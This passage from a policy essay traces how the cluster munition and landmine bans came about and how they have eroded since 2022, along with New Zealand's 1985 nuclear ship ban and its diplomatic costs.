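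The new tests began on 18 September 2006. Crews fired 192 shells containing 9,408 bomblets from 17 to 21 kilometres away onto a prepared field of sand and gravel, where sensors recorded each explosion. The weather was perfect and the shells were in excellent condition. Even so, 104 bomblets failed to explode, a rate of 1.11 percent, which exceeded the 1 percent standard. The other type of shell met the standard.

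By then Israel had used the same bomblet in its 34-day war with Hizbullah in July and August, when it fired huge numbers of submunitions into southern Lebanon, many of them in the last days. In late October Ove Dullum, a physicist at Norway's defence research establishment, went with Østern to see the results. Dullum at first told Chris Clark, who ran the UN clearance centre there, that careful tests had put the failure rate at 1 percent. After visiting the sites, Dullum conceded that Clark was right and estimated that 5 to 10 percent of the M-85s had failed. The best-documented sites pointed to the upper end of that range. At a 10 percent failure rate, the bomblets at Hjerkinn would have left about 940 duds instead of 104.

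This removed the best argument for keeping the shells, but the government had probably already decided. On 24 October, before Dullum had finished his work in Lebanon, Støre told parliament that Norway would take the lead in seeking an international ban. On 3 November the government extended the moratorium until such a ban existed, saying this would give Norway credibility in its campaign.

Norway gave up more than Belgium had with its mines, because its army still considered the shells useful. Norway borders Russia and would depend on its NATO allies in a war. Some officials in the foreign and defence ministries feared that a treaty made outside the CCW would damage the alliance, above all relations with the United States. The government had anticipated this resistance and, in March 2006, put the whole issue under a special project led by Steffen Kongstad, a diplomat who had worked on the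 Mine Ban Treaty. Kongstad had Støre's support, but some officials kept objecting that a treaty would harm the alliance until the final negotiations.

### The coalition and the failed review

The Cluster Munition Coalition, an alliance of campaign and aid groups, formed in November 2003 and was short of money and staff in its first years. It asked states to stop using cluster munitions until they had solved the humanitarian problems, because hardly any government would have considered a complete ban. Its members disagreed about whether to seek a ban instead. Human Rights Watch and Mines Action Canada wanted to prohibit inaccurate and unreliable cluster munitions, which they thought governments would accept more easily. Moyes and Thomas Nash, the coalition's coordinator, feared that this would return the argument to the CCW's technical discussions about good and bad bomblets.

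The members did agree on tactics. They would treat the CCW's November 2006 review conference as a final test, and if it did not agree to negotiate, they would say it had failed and support a new process. This gave governments loyal to the CCW a chance to see it fail before anyone asked them to leave.

At the review conference, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan called for limits on the weapon, and Sweden gathered 25 states behind a declaration seeking a partial ban. They included Lithuania, which has since left the treaty that followed. The conference instead adopted a weaker text that Britain had drafted with China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. This text provided for one more meeting of experts on how existing law applied.

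On the second-to-last day, Støre announced that Norway would hold its own conference. The head of the American delegation said that the United States was disappointed and that the initiative would weaken the CCW. British diplomats were annoyed too, because they had just spent days putting together a compromise.

### From Oslo to Dublin

Norway had hoped that about 30 governments would come to Oslo in February 2007, but 49 came. Of these, 46 promised to conclude a treaty by 2008 that would ban "cluster munitions that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". Japan, Poland and Romania did not join them. Brazil, China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States took no part in the Oslo process.

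The declaration was deliberately ambiguous. Countries that wanted a total ban could argue that all cluster munitions cause unacceptable harm, while countries with modern stocks could hope that theirs did not. Germany wanted to write its own definition into the declaration, but Norway postponed the question because it would have been hard to settle in a day and a half, and several large European states might have left if Norway had tried. The declaration also meant that, in the later debate, a government that wanted an exemption had to show that its weapon did not cause unacceptable harm.

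The declaration set out further meetings, and delegates discussed the draft treaty at conferences in Lima, Vienna and Wellington. The final negotiations opened in Dublin on 19 May 2008 with 107 governments and more than 250 campaigners. The chairman, the Irish diplomat Dáithí O'Ceallaigh, hoped for consensus but told the delegates that they would adopt a convention by the end of the following week in any case.

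About fifteen governments, including Britain, France, Germany and Australia, wanted exemptions or a transition period in which they could keep banned weapons. Most African, Latin American and Pacific states wanted neither. Don MacKay of New Zealand, who led the talks on the definition, asked supporters of each exemption to explain what harm their weapon would do, and often called on a former British army bomb disposal expert to assess the answers. He held most of these discussions in open sessions attended by campaigners and the Red Cross. The proposals to exempt all bomblets with self-destruct devices failed.

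One solution came from Dullum, who had suggested adding weight limits to the definition to close loopholes without banning weapons that did not cause the same problems. France liked the idea because an upper limit would exempt its runway-attack munition, and Norway formally proposed it in Dublin. The resulting definition was stricter than the Belgian one, though both allowed some guided anti-vehicle weapons.

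| | Belgium's second law, 2006 | Dublin text, 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke and electronic countermeasures | Exempt | Exempt |
| Weapons against vehicles | Exempt if designed only to destroy armoured vehicles | Exempt if each submunition detects and engages a single target |
| Number of submunitions | No limit | Fewer than ten |
| Weight of each submunition | No limit | More than 4 kilograms |
| Protection against duds | Must not explode through a person's presence or contact | Electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation |

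The Dublin text exempted guided weapons only if they met every one of its conditions. It allowed French-Swedish and German artillery shells that each carry two guided submunitions, but banned an American bomb with similar technology because it had too many submunitions and they were too light. Some campaigners in Dublin were angry that their representatives had accepted any exemption, after months of demanding a treaty with none.

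Borrie describes the result as "not dissimilar" to the Belgian law, but the resemblance is weak evidence that the drafters copied Belgium. In June 2005, nine months before the Belgian House passed its second law, Norway's ethics council had already exempted guided weapons with no more than ten submunitions. Officials in Norway, Belgium and Dublin all had to decide what to do about the same new weapons, which some of the governments in Dublin owned or wanted.

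The other major dispute was over joint operations with the United States. Its allies feared that their soldiers could be prosecuted if they called for American support and American forces used cluster munitions. According to *Understanding international efforts to address the humanitarian impacts of cluster munitions, 2003-08* (Borrie, 2012), diplomatic cables later released by WikiLeaks support the view that Washington had manufactured the problem to slow its allies down. The allies' lawyers nevertheless treated it as real.

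Article 21 addressed this by allowing members to take part in military operations with states outside the treaty. But members must tell those states about their treaty obligations and discourage them from using cluster munitions. Members may not use the weapons, or expressly request their use when the choice of munition is theirs alone. The article also met the main objection of the Norwegian officials who had worried about the alliance.

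### How Britain changed sides

In November 2006 Britain wrote the text that kept the CCW from negotiating, and eighteen months later it accepted a ban on its entire stock. Britain was a recent user of cluster munitions, a close ally of the United States and a permanent member of the UN Security Council. Norway had worked to bring Britain to Oslo, partly because Støre thought other allies would then find it harder to call the initiative anti-NATO.

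British campaigners had begun by attacking the government's evidence. In 2005 the academic Brian Rappert went through years of official papers for Landmine Action and found that the government, which claimed to have balanced military needs against the risk to civilians, had made no practical assessment of the harm to them. *The Independent* put the story on its front page. Soon afterwards Britain's own tests showed that the M-85 failed more than twice as often as officials had claimed. Norway's findings in Lebanon made the British position even harder to defend, since the two armies had the same bomblet. Norway could not have weakened Britain's case in this way if it had never owned the weapon.

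The British government was also divided. Just before the 2006 review, the development minister, Hilary Benn, wrote to cabinet colleagues questioning the use of cluster munitions, and the letter reached *The Times*. Britain went to Oslo but insisted that the new process must not run parallel to the CCW. On the last morning, Benn was still pressing the foreign and defence ministries to join the declaration. In November 2007 the prime minister, Gordon Brown, said that Britain aimed to ban cluster munitions that caused unacceptable harm, and campaigners could now hold him to that promise.

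Landmine Action and Oxfam lobbied Britain's foreign, defence and development ministers together over breakfast in January 2008. Before the Dublin conference they commissioned a poll in which nearly 80 percent of respondents wanted Britain to support a treaty. On the opening day several retired generals, including Sir Michael Rose and Sir Rupert Smith, urged the government in *The Times* to give up its remaining cluster munitions, which undermined the argument that soldiers needed them. Labour was also heading for defeat in a by-election that week, and a humanitarian success would have been welcome.

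On 21 May Brown's office said he had told the negotiators to work intensively for a ban and had asked the defence ministry to reassess the remaining weapons. Borrie suspects the government had in effect decided by then to join, and that its diplomats spent the following week seeking the best terms. They accepted having no transition period and dropped their demand for a clause allowing members to host foreign forces that kept or used cluster munitions, although the United States had bases on British territory. On 28 May Brown announced that Britain would take all its cluster munitions out of service.

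Petrova's 2016 article on Britain, *Rhetorical Entrapment and Normative Enticement*, explains the decision to join by the two processes in its title. The government had claimed to be a humanitarian leader, so opposing the treaty would have exposed it as inconsistent (entrapment), while joining would earn it credit for leadership (enticement). The events of 2007 and 2008 fit this explanation well. But Britain's choice was easier than it looked from outside, because its older bombs were already due for retirement, its newest bomblet had failed its tests, and Article 21 protected its operations with American forces. Similar pressure might have achieved much less against a weapon that the generals still wanted.

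On 30 May 2008, 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions. It opened for signature in Oslo that December and entered into force on 1 August 2010. The CCW continued to discuss weaker rules until late 2011, when more than 50 states, most of which had already joined the new treaty, rejected a draft they thought would undermine the ban. Because the CCW decides by consensus, this time their objections blocked the draft.

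## Outsiders and withdrawals: how far the two bans hold

The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and the two Koreas have never joined either treaty, and they hold most of the world's remaining mines and cluster munitions. If the bans had affected only their members, they would have disarmed mainly governments that did not expect to need the weapons. But for about twenty years, several countries outside the treaties also made, sold or used less of the banned weapons. That restraint has weakened since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and five members have withdrawn, one of them from both treaties.

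### What the members have done

The Mine Ban Treaty has 162 members, about four-fifths of all states, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). In it, the British mine-clearance charity MAG summarises the latest report of the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, the campaigners' research project. The Convention on Cluster Munitions has 112 members, the latest being Vanuatu, according to DanChurchAid, a Danish aid organisation.

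| | Mine Ban Treaty | Convention on Cluster Munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Members in late 2026 | 162 | 112 |
| Weapons that members have destroyed | More than 55 million mines | 1.49 million munitions, holding 179 million submunitions |
| Withdrawals | 5 | 1 |
| People killed or injured in 2025 | At least 6,929, including by other unexploded munitions | At least 1,063 |

Human Rights Watch (2024) credits the treaty with reducing production of anti-personnel mines and nearly ending the trade in them. More than 50 countries once made these mines, but *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, 2025) lists twelve producers, all outside the treaty, including China and Russia.

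Members of the cluster munition ban have an even better record. They have destroyed every stockpile they reported, and 18 of the 28 that reported contaminated land have declared it clear, according to an official paper of the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026). Mines Action Canada reports no confirmed use, production or transfer by any member since it joined. The mine ban, by contrast, has had violations. Yemen, for example, admitted that its forces laid mines in 2011.

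Casualty figures are an imperfect measure of how well the norm is holding, because they combine new use with old contamination and can rise in a year when fewer armies lay mines. Of the 6,929 people that mines and unexploded munitions killed or injured in 2025, 1,891 were in Myanmar and 1,602 in Syria, according to The New Indian Express' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Neither country belongs to the treaty. In Myanmar the army and its opponents are both laying mines, but in Syria the number rose because civilians went home to land that the war had left contaminated.

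The rise in cluster munition casualties is more worrying. MAG (2026) reports an increase of nearly 240 percent on 2024, and 87 percent of the victims were civilians.

### Bower's argument

In *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), the political scientist Adam Bower studies the Mine Ban Treaty and the International Criminal Court, neither of which the United States, Russia or China has joined. He argues that a treaty with precise duties and many members can set the standard by which governments judge one another, including governments that rejected it. A state outside the Mine Ban Treaty then has to explain itself when it uses a mine, and it may limit its own conduct or adopt parts of the rule without signing. Bower's argument contradicts scholars' frequent assumption that a treaty needs the strongest states because they have the most to give up and the means to punish cheating.

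The history of the mine ban gives this argument some support. At Oslo in 1997, the other delegations rejected the exceptions the United States wanted, which kept the rule simple enough that anyone could see who was breaking it. But an outsider's restraint is weak evidence for Bower's argument if it began before the treaty or ended as soon as the outsider needed the weapon, and the American record includes some of both.

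### The United States

Since 1997 almost every president has changed American policy on mines, cluster munitions or both.

| President | Anti-personnel mines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton | Promised in 1998 to join the treaty by 2006 if the military found alternatives | Set a 1 percent failure limit for new weapons in 2001 |
| George W. Bush | Dropped the aim of joining in 2004, but gave up mines without a self-destruct device after 2010 | Decided in 2008 to stop using weapons that failed more than 1 percent of the time after 2018 |
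| Obama | Pledged in 2014 not to produce or acquire any more, and limited use to Korea | Kept the 2018 deadline |
| Trump, first term | Lifted the Korea limit in 2020 | Dropped the deadline in 2017 |
| Biden | Restored the Korea limit in 2022, then approved mines for Ukraine in 2024 | Began sending them to Ukraine in 2023 |
| Trump, second term | Reversed Biden's limits in December 2025 | Signed a contract for Israeli-made weapons in 2025 |

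Until 2024 American conduct on mines was much closer to the treaty than these reversals suggest. In the treaty's first 25 years American forces used a single anti-personnel munition, in Afghanistan in 2002. The country had stopped exporting mines in 1992 and stopped making them in 1997, and its stockpile fell from about 10 million in 2002 to about 3 million in 2014. The Obama and Biden administrations described their policies as matching the treaty's requirements outside Korea. Washington was measuring itself by a rule it had refused to accept, which is the kind of influence Bower describes.

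The mine treaty does not fully explain American restraint. The export moratorium came five years before it, and the United States fought no war in this period in which it badly needed mines. Its restraint also depended on decisions that the next president could reverse. The timing supports Bower's argument better on cluster munitions, because the Bush administration set its 2018 deadline within weeks of the Dublin conference. The last American manufacturer, Textron, stopped making the weapons in 2016 and partly blamed the political climate.

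Ukraine was a harder test of the stigma against cluster munitions. Congress had barred exports of those that fail more than 1 percent of the time, and in July 2023 Biden used a waiver to send them anyway. The Monitor counted at least seven transfers by October 2024, according to Particle.news' *New Monitor Report Finds Over 1,200 Civilian Casualties From Cluster Munitions*. Some apparently passed through Germany, which has joined the ban. Biden publicly called the decision difficult, and Britain, Canada and Spain distanced themselves from it. The stigma therefore affected how Biden justified the transfers but did not stop them.

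In November 2024, Biden approved sending mines to Ukraine, breaking a 32-year export moratorium. Ukraine has never joined the cluster munition ban, but it has belonged to the Mine Ban Treaty since 2005 and had therefore promised never to acquire such mines.

In December 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had reversed Biden's remaining limits on mines. US policy on cluster munitions has moved in a similar direction. Israel signed a three-year contract in September 2025 to make them for the United States, according to Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026 Major Findings* (2026). Israel had announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making them, according to The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026). In August 2026 the State Department told Congress of a planned delivery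 of almost 50,000 American-made cluster munitions, and the Monitor reports signs that the United States intends to resume production.

### Russia and China

Russia has used both weapons throughout its war in Ukraine, and the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor has found evidence that North Korea supplied it with cluster munitions. In 2023 Russia became the first country to vote against the yearly UN resolution supporting the mine ban, according to the Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2024 Major Findings* (2024). It had previously abstained, which at least avoided open opposition, but by 2023 it evidently no longer cared to do that. I can find little in Russia's wartime conduct that supports Bower.

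China fits his argument better. It has voted for the same resolution since 2005, although it has not joined the treaty and still appears on the Monitor's list of producers. In 2014 it told the Monitor that it had fewer than 5 million mines, while researchers had once estimated 110 million. Nobody outside the Chinese government can check the 2014 figure, and the army may simply have been disposing of old stock. China has also not fought a major war since the treaty came into force, so it has given up little by holding back.

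Another sign that the stigma reaches outsiders is that Israel and Cambodia, neither of which has joined the cluster munition ban, both protested when they believed an enemy had used these weapons against them (Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, 2025). Both evidently expected the accusation to damage the other side. But a government can condemn a weapon used against it and still want the weapon for itself, as Israel's contract with the United States shows.

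### The withdrawals

Lithuania's parliament voted in July 2024 to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions, and the exit took effect on 6 March 2025. Lithuania was the first state to leave the treaty, according to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Major Findings Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025). Its government argued that the country needed every effective weapon against a large invading army. Estonia, Latvia, Poland and Finland had never joined the convention, so leaving brought Lithuania into line with its neighbours.

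Twelve days later the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty as well. Finland announced in April that it also intended to leave. All five countries cited the threat from Russia. Latvia's parliament was the first to approve withdrawal.

| Country | Joined the Mine Ban Treaty | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
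| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

The military case for leaving the mine ban was stronger than it had been in 1997. Campaigners argued then, with support from a Red Cross study of past wars, that anti-personnel mines had little effect on the outcome of battles. In 2023 Russian minefields helped to stop Ukraine's counteroffensive. Small countries with long borders and few soldiers concluded that mines could delay an invader until their allies arrived. They also objected to a rule that bound them but not Russia.

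Ukraine had the strongest reason to leave but could not do so lawfully. The treaty allows a member to withdraw on six months' notice, but a member at war when the notice ends remains bound until the war is over. In July 2025 Ukraine instead notified the UN that it was suspending the treaty, arguing that it had joined in peacetime and could not have foreseen an invasion on this scale. In UN Geneva's *UNIDIR Press conference* (2025), the Monitor's researchers replied that the treaty forbids mines "under any circumstances" and allows no reservations. They accepted that the other five exits were legal, because none of those countries was at war. Switzerland also rejects the suspension, as do Canada and the UN, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

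Oddly, the law therefore let the countries that feared an invasion leave, but not the one that Russia had invaded. The drafters had a good reason for the rule, since a ban that members can drop in wartime would protect few civilians. But the rule also gives governments a reason to leave before a war starts, and the five may have had this in mind. It has not restrained Ukraine much. Ukraine accepted the American mines, and UN News (2025) reports signs that its forces have used mines.

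### What followed in 2026

The exits soon led to orders for new weapons. Overton (2026), in *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines threatens to reverse decades*, criticises a plan, made public in October, to acquire roughly as many mines as Finland destroyed after it joined the treaty. Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reports that Poland and Finland together plan to manufacture millions. Poland wants them for East Shield, a fortified line along its borders with Russia and Belarus, and one of its deputy defence ministers has spoken of selling some to Ukraine. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), published alongside the Monitor's November report, lists new use, production and acquisition of mines among the causes of the year's casualties.

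The bans also lost funding. The United States had been the largest donor to mine clearance, supporting the goals of a treaty it had not joined, but it froze its foreign aid in early 2025. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026) describes disrupted clearance in Southeast Asia and reduced capacity in Afghanistan, Iraq and South Sudan. Other major donors have also begun to cut back. Even so, members of the cluster munition ban cleared or released 15 percent more land in 2025 than in the previous year.

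### The defenders' reply

Supporters of the treaties answer the military argument by pointing to the long-term harm mines cause. Mark Hiznay, who edits the Landmine Monitor's work on ban policy, said in a press release from the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) that clearing land and helping new victims can take decades and enormous resources. Handicap International acknowledges in *Landminen im Faktencheck* (2026) that mines are cheap to make, but denies that this makes them indispensable for guarding a border. The Red Cross takes the same view in its 2026 statement, *These weapons belong in the past*.

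The governments that left answer part of this by saying that they would lay mines only in a crisis, on their own territory, and would record where they put them. Belgium's defence ministry defended its minefields similarly in 1995. Mapping would reduce the danger to civilians, but it would be hard to keep up during a retreat, and Estonian or Finnish farmers would still be living beside the minefields after the war. The ban's defenders are right about these costs, but a government that believes it may lose its country will accept them. Neither side has much evidence on how well mines would deter Russia.

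Defenders also point out that the bans are still gaining members. The Marshall Islands and Tonga joined the Mine Ban Treaty in 2025. Lebanon followed in 2026, despite its repeated wars with Israel, and has until November 2036 to clear its mined land, according to Libnanews' *Mines antipersonnel* (2026). Vanuatu's accession gave the cluster munition ban as many members as it had before Lithuania left.

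### Who left and who stayed

The five countries that left the Mine Ban Treaty all border Russia, and none of them had joined quickly. Poland signed in 1997 but took fifteen years to ratify, and Finland stayed out for just as long because of its eastern border. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, these governments joined during the norm cascade, when membership had become normal for a European democracy, but had not internalised the norm. When the threat from Russia grew, Finland returned to its earlier position, and its parliament approved withdrawal by 157 votes to 18.

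The states that had led the campaigns all stayed, including Belgium, Austria, Canada and Norway. Most of them are far from Russia, so staying has required little sacrifice. Norway, however, borders Russia in the Arctic, and its government publicly regretted Finland's decision to leave. Norway may have stayed because leaving would have meant repudiating its own diplomacy on both bans, but its border is short and remote, which may explain its choice just as well.

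Four governments announced together that they planned to leave the mine ban, and a fifth followed within weeks, so none of them had to face the criticism alone. Finnemore and Sikkink describe governments joining a norm because their peers have, and here governments left one for the same reason. The withdrawals have not spread beyond Russia's neighbours so far. Leaving does not seem to have hurt Finland's standing much, since eight months later it joined Norway in leading the call on frontier AI.

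The norm has weakened more among the states that never joined. The United States was sending cluster munitions to Ukraine a year before Lithuania's parliament voted to leave the ban, and mines four months before the joint announcement by Poland and the Baltic states. This order does not prove that the American example influenced them, since all were reacting to the same war. But once their main ally was supplying both weapons to a country they admired, they had much less reason to be ashamed of wanting them.

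## Nuclear weapons: New Zealand's ship ban and Austria's pledge

New Zealand and Austria had no nuclear weapons to give up, whereas Belgium had mines to destroy when it banned them and Norway had cluster shells. Both New Zealand and Austria had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement under which every member except the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. They could only refuse to cooperate with other states' weapons, and most states are in a similar position on frontier AI. In 1985 New Zealand turned away an American warship that might have carried nuclear weapons, and the United States stopped guaranteeing its defence. In 2014 Austria promised to work towards a worldwide prohibition. A treaty followed in 2017, and 75 states have joined it, none of which has nuclear weapons.

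### A ban and an alliance

New Zealand joined ANZUS, a defence pact with Australia and the United States, in 1951. The Labour government elected in 1972 protested against French nuclear tests in the Pacific and declined to invite American nuclear-powered ships, according to *Cold War abates*, an entry in Te Ara, the government's online encyclopedia. Later governments let the ships back in. Labour returned to power under David Lange in July 1984, having promised to make the country nuclear-free.

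Most voters wanted both the ban and the alliance. In polls, around three-quarters firmly supported ANZUS, and just as many opposed nuclear weapons in New Zealand's harbours, according to *Friendly Fire*, a history by Gerald Hensley, who advised Lange. Lange told the Americans that the ban was about ship visits and need not affect the treaty. But the US Navy would neither confirm nor deny that a particular ship carried nuclear weapons, so a government that insisted on knowing could receive only American warships that obviously had none.

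Hensley describes a breakfast in August 1984 at which the Australian prime minister, Bob Hawke, told Lange that ANZUS and ship visits could not be separated. By Hawke's account, Lange admitted that he was not really convinced by the policy and said the left of his party had fashioned it. Hawke thought little of Lange, so his account may not be fully reliable. But it fits the usual first stage of a norm, when governments act under pressure from their own citizens. Nearly 40 New Zealand towns and boroughs had declared themselves nuclear-free. Hensley adds that the more often Lange defended the policy abroad, the harder he found it to retreat.

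### The Buchanan and the law

Late in 1984 the United States asked to send the USS Buchanan, a guided-missile destroyer from 1962, to New Zealand. According to *USS Buchanan refused entry to New Zealand*, on the culture ministry's NZHistory website, the ship was unlikely to carry nuclear weapons, and American officials hoped that New Zealand would let it in without much fuss. Lange had hoped for a less ambiguous ship and recalled that "near-uncertainty was not now enough for us". Letting in the Buchanan would have looked like surrender, whatever it carried. The government refused on 4 February 1985.

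Lange introduced a bill that December to put the policy into law, and Parliament passed it in June 1987. Under the *New Zealand Nuclear Free Zone, Disarmament, and Arms Control Act 1987*, no citizen or resident may make, acquire, possess or control a nuclear explosive device in the country, or help anyone else to do so. Government employees may not do so abroad either. The act also bans stationing and testing the devices in New Zealand, and it bans biological weapons. Anyone who breaks these rules faces up to ten years in prison.

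These criminal provisions banned acts that no one was planning, but the provisions on ship visits mattered abroad. The prime minister may admit a foreign warship to New Zealand's internal waters, which include its ports, only if "satisfied" that it will not be carrying a nuclear explosive device. The act bars nuclear-powered ships outright. It exempts ships that are only passing through the territorial sea, as international law requires.

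The word "satisfied" left room for a later compromise. The act does not require the visiting navy to declare anything, so a prime minister can rely on other evidence about the ship. Thirty years later, John Key relied on such evidence. *US Navy to return to New Zealand after 30-year rift over nukes* (Robson, 2016) reports that Key said a country need not declare a ship nuclear-free if its specifications showed that it was. Officials at the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade now assess each vessel's capabilities before the prime minister decides.

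### What New Zealand lost and kept

The United States cut intelligence and military ties and downgraded political contacts within days of the refusal. In August 1986 it formally suspended its security obligations to New Zealand under ANZUS, as The Christian Science Monitor's *New Zealand military says defense rift with US hurts* reported that autumn. Washington classed New Zealand as a friend but no longer an ally, and any military cooperation required a special waiver. American officials had threatened in December 1985 to end the alliance if New Zealand made the ban law. They carried out the threat before Parliament voted, so the government had much less to lose by passing the act.

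New Zealand's armed forces bore most of the burden of the ship ban. In 1985 New Zealand cancelled or restructured 22 joint exercises and lost about 6,000 man-days of training, according to official papers described in *Defence Ministry stops, restructures exercises*, a newspaper report in the Papers Past digital archive. These exercises had been the small force's only regular practice with large, technically advanced forces. Exercises with Malaysia and Singapore continued, but the navy found those exercises less demanding.

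*New Zealand Defence Policy Under Labour* (Jennings, 1987), a thesis written in Canberra, describes the loss of informal access as perhaps the most serious consequence of the break. New Zealand officials used to call their Pentagon counterparts directly, and American officials who reviewed the relationship in 1985 were reportedly surprised at how much influence this gave New Zealand. After the break, every request had to go through formal channels. A senior defence official told Jennings that New Zealand now ranked lower with the Americans than any country "this side of Albania". Jennings concluded that the armed forces had lost capability and that the government's plan for greater self-reliance had largely failed. Much of the evidence came from confidential interviews with defence and foreign ministry officials, whose own work the policy had made harder, but the cancelled exercises are a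 matter of record.

The United States only partly cut off intelligence to New Zealand, which belonged to the Five Eyes, an arrangement for sharing intercepted communications with the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Some officials in Washington wanted to expel New Zealand, but the head of the US National Security Agency (NSA) argued against damaging the arrangement, according to *Signals Intelligence in New Zealand during the Cold War* (Filer, 2019). The United States gave New Zealand much less material and reportedly asked the other three members to remove American content from what they passed on. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency kept sending its own intercepts to its partners. After French agents bombed the Greenpeace ship Rainbow Warrior in Auckland in July 1985, the agency could still ask the NSA and its British counterpart to monitor telephone connections in Paris.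 The government also gave the agency more money and staff, and in 1989 it opened a satellite interception station that made the country less dependent on others.

Declassified American documents showed in 1989 that low-level military cooperation had also continued, partly through the communications facilities for Antarctic flights at Christchurch (Wilson, in *‘U.S. links continue’*).

New Zealand's trade with the United States hardly suffered after the ship ban. According to Te Ara, the United States took a larger share of New Zealand's exports and supplied a larger share of its imports in 1990 than in 1984. American companies also bought heavily into the state enterprises that the Labour government was selling. The United States confined its punishment to defence and intelligence, where New Zealand depended on American goodwill.

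### Why the punishment was so severe

In a December 1985 report archived by Papers Past, a US Defense Department official admitted that the United States had little need of New Zealand's ports or its four frigates. The official explained the cuts by saying, "we want to remind allies that a treaty is a treaty". Washington was worried that others would follow New Zealand.

The United States worried most about the ban's effect on Japan. Japan had promised since 1967 not to make, possess or admit nuclear weapons, but much of the US Seventh Fleet used Japanese ports, and some of those ships almost certainly carried them. Both governments avoided the subject. If Japanese voters had asked why their government could not demand the same assurance as New Zealand, the alliance would have been in question. Hensley reports that the American official Paul Wolfowitz said any comparison with Japan "caused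 the Japan desk in State to leave the ground". The Japanese prime minister, Yasuhiro Nakasone, was so keen to avoid the subject that he pretended to sleep on a long car journey with Lange in January 1985.

No other American ally closed its ports. Lange often said that the policy was not for export, although he also defended it in a debate at the Oxford Union in 1985. Australia had rejected it by August 1984, six months before the Buchanan affair, so it was not deterred by New Zealand's punishment. In August 1985, six months after New Zealand applied its ban, the region's governments signed an Australian-sponsored treaty making the South Pacific a nuclear-free zone. New Zealand's neighbours did not adopt its ban, and Article 5 of the treaty lets each member decide whether to allow visits by foreign ships.

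Denmark came closest to following New Zealand. It already barred nuclear weapons from its territory in peacetime but did not ask visiting ships about them. In April 1988 its parliament voted to make the government remind visiting warships of the ban. Britain and the United States objected, the prime minister called an election, and the next government settled for a milder formula. The American response to New Zealand may have made Danish politicians more cautious, though NATO membership alone gave them reason to be.

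### Isolation or standing

The rift lasted about 25 years and healed in stages. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that American surface ships would no longer normally carry nuclear weapons. His decision removed much of the practical dispute, though the end of the Cold War explains it better than anything New Zealand did. The ban on nuclear-powered ships was still an obstacle to an alliance, according to *NZ - US Relations*, an archived American embassy page.

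Relations with the United States improved after New Zealand sent troops to Afghanistan in 2001. The two governments signed declarations on security cooperation in 2010 and 2012, and in 2013 a New Zealand warship visited an American base for the first time since the split (CSIS, *The U.S.-New Zealand Partnership*). In November 2016 an American warship visited New Zealand for the first time since 1983 (Congressional Research Service, 2017). The United States has never formally restored its ANZUS guarantee, and New Zealand has never repealed the act. The act will also keep out the nuclear-powered submarines that Australia plans to acquire (investingLive, *New Zealand does not permit nuclear-powered vessels*, 2021).

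Critics at the time thought the ban was a harmful mistake. *Dealing with Wayward New Zealand*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, argued that the country had in effect left the alliance. Critics within New Zealand, as Te Ara summarises them, said that it had become a free rider on other countries' security, damaged its relationship with Australia and lost credibility in Asia. The claim about Asia has some support, since Malaysia and Singapore valued its battalion in Singapore partly because New Zealand's ANZUS membership gave them an indirect link to the United States.

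Supporters believed the ban gave New Zealand an independent foreign policy and a distinctive voice in the world. *Aotearoa-New Zealand's Nuclear Prohibition Law* quotes Lange's concession that "we are a small country and what we can do is limited", though he thought New Zealand had to start somewhere. Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear free New Zealand after Panetta comes calling* praises him for holding out against American and Australian pressure. The policy also became secure at home. The National Party, which had opposed the act, promised before the 1990 election to keep it, and every government since has done so.

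The evidence for greater standing abroad is weaker. In 2010 President Obama invited Key to a summit on nuclear security and said that New Zealand had "well and truly earned a place at the table" (Congressional Research Service, 2013). By then New Zealand had been helping the United States in Afghanistan for nine years, which probably counted for at least as much. *New Zealand Nuclear Free Zone, Disarmament and Arms Control Act*, an essay by campaigners, claims that the law also paved the way for a global ban. But Latin American governments had banned nuclear weapons from their region in 1967, and the global treaty came thirty years after New Zealand's act.

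New Zealand played a visible part in the diplomacy that led to the treaty. In October 2013 its ambassador delivered a statement at the United Nations on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons on behalf of 125 states, and a year later 155 states backed a similar one. New Zealand was a credible spokesman because it had already made sacrifices for its position. But Austria and Mexico led the same effort without having made comparable sacrifices.

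### From Oslo to the Austrian pledge

The organisers of the effort that produced the treaty borrowed their method from the campaigns against mines and cluster munitions, focusing on what the weapons do to people rather than on the balance of power between the states that own them. Norway hosted the first conference on the subject in Oslo in March 2013, where experts described the effects of a detonation and the chair concluded that no state or international body could cope with the immediate emergency. Mexico held the second in February 2014, and Austria held the third in Vienna that December. The five nuclear-armed members of the NPT stayed away from the first two, but the United States and Britain attended the third.

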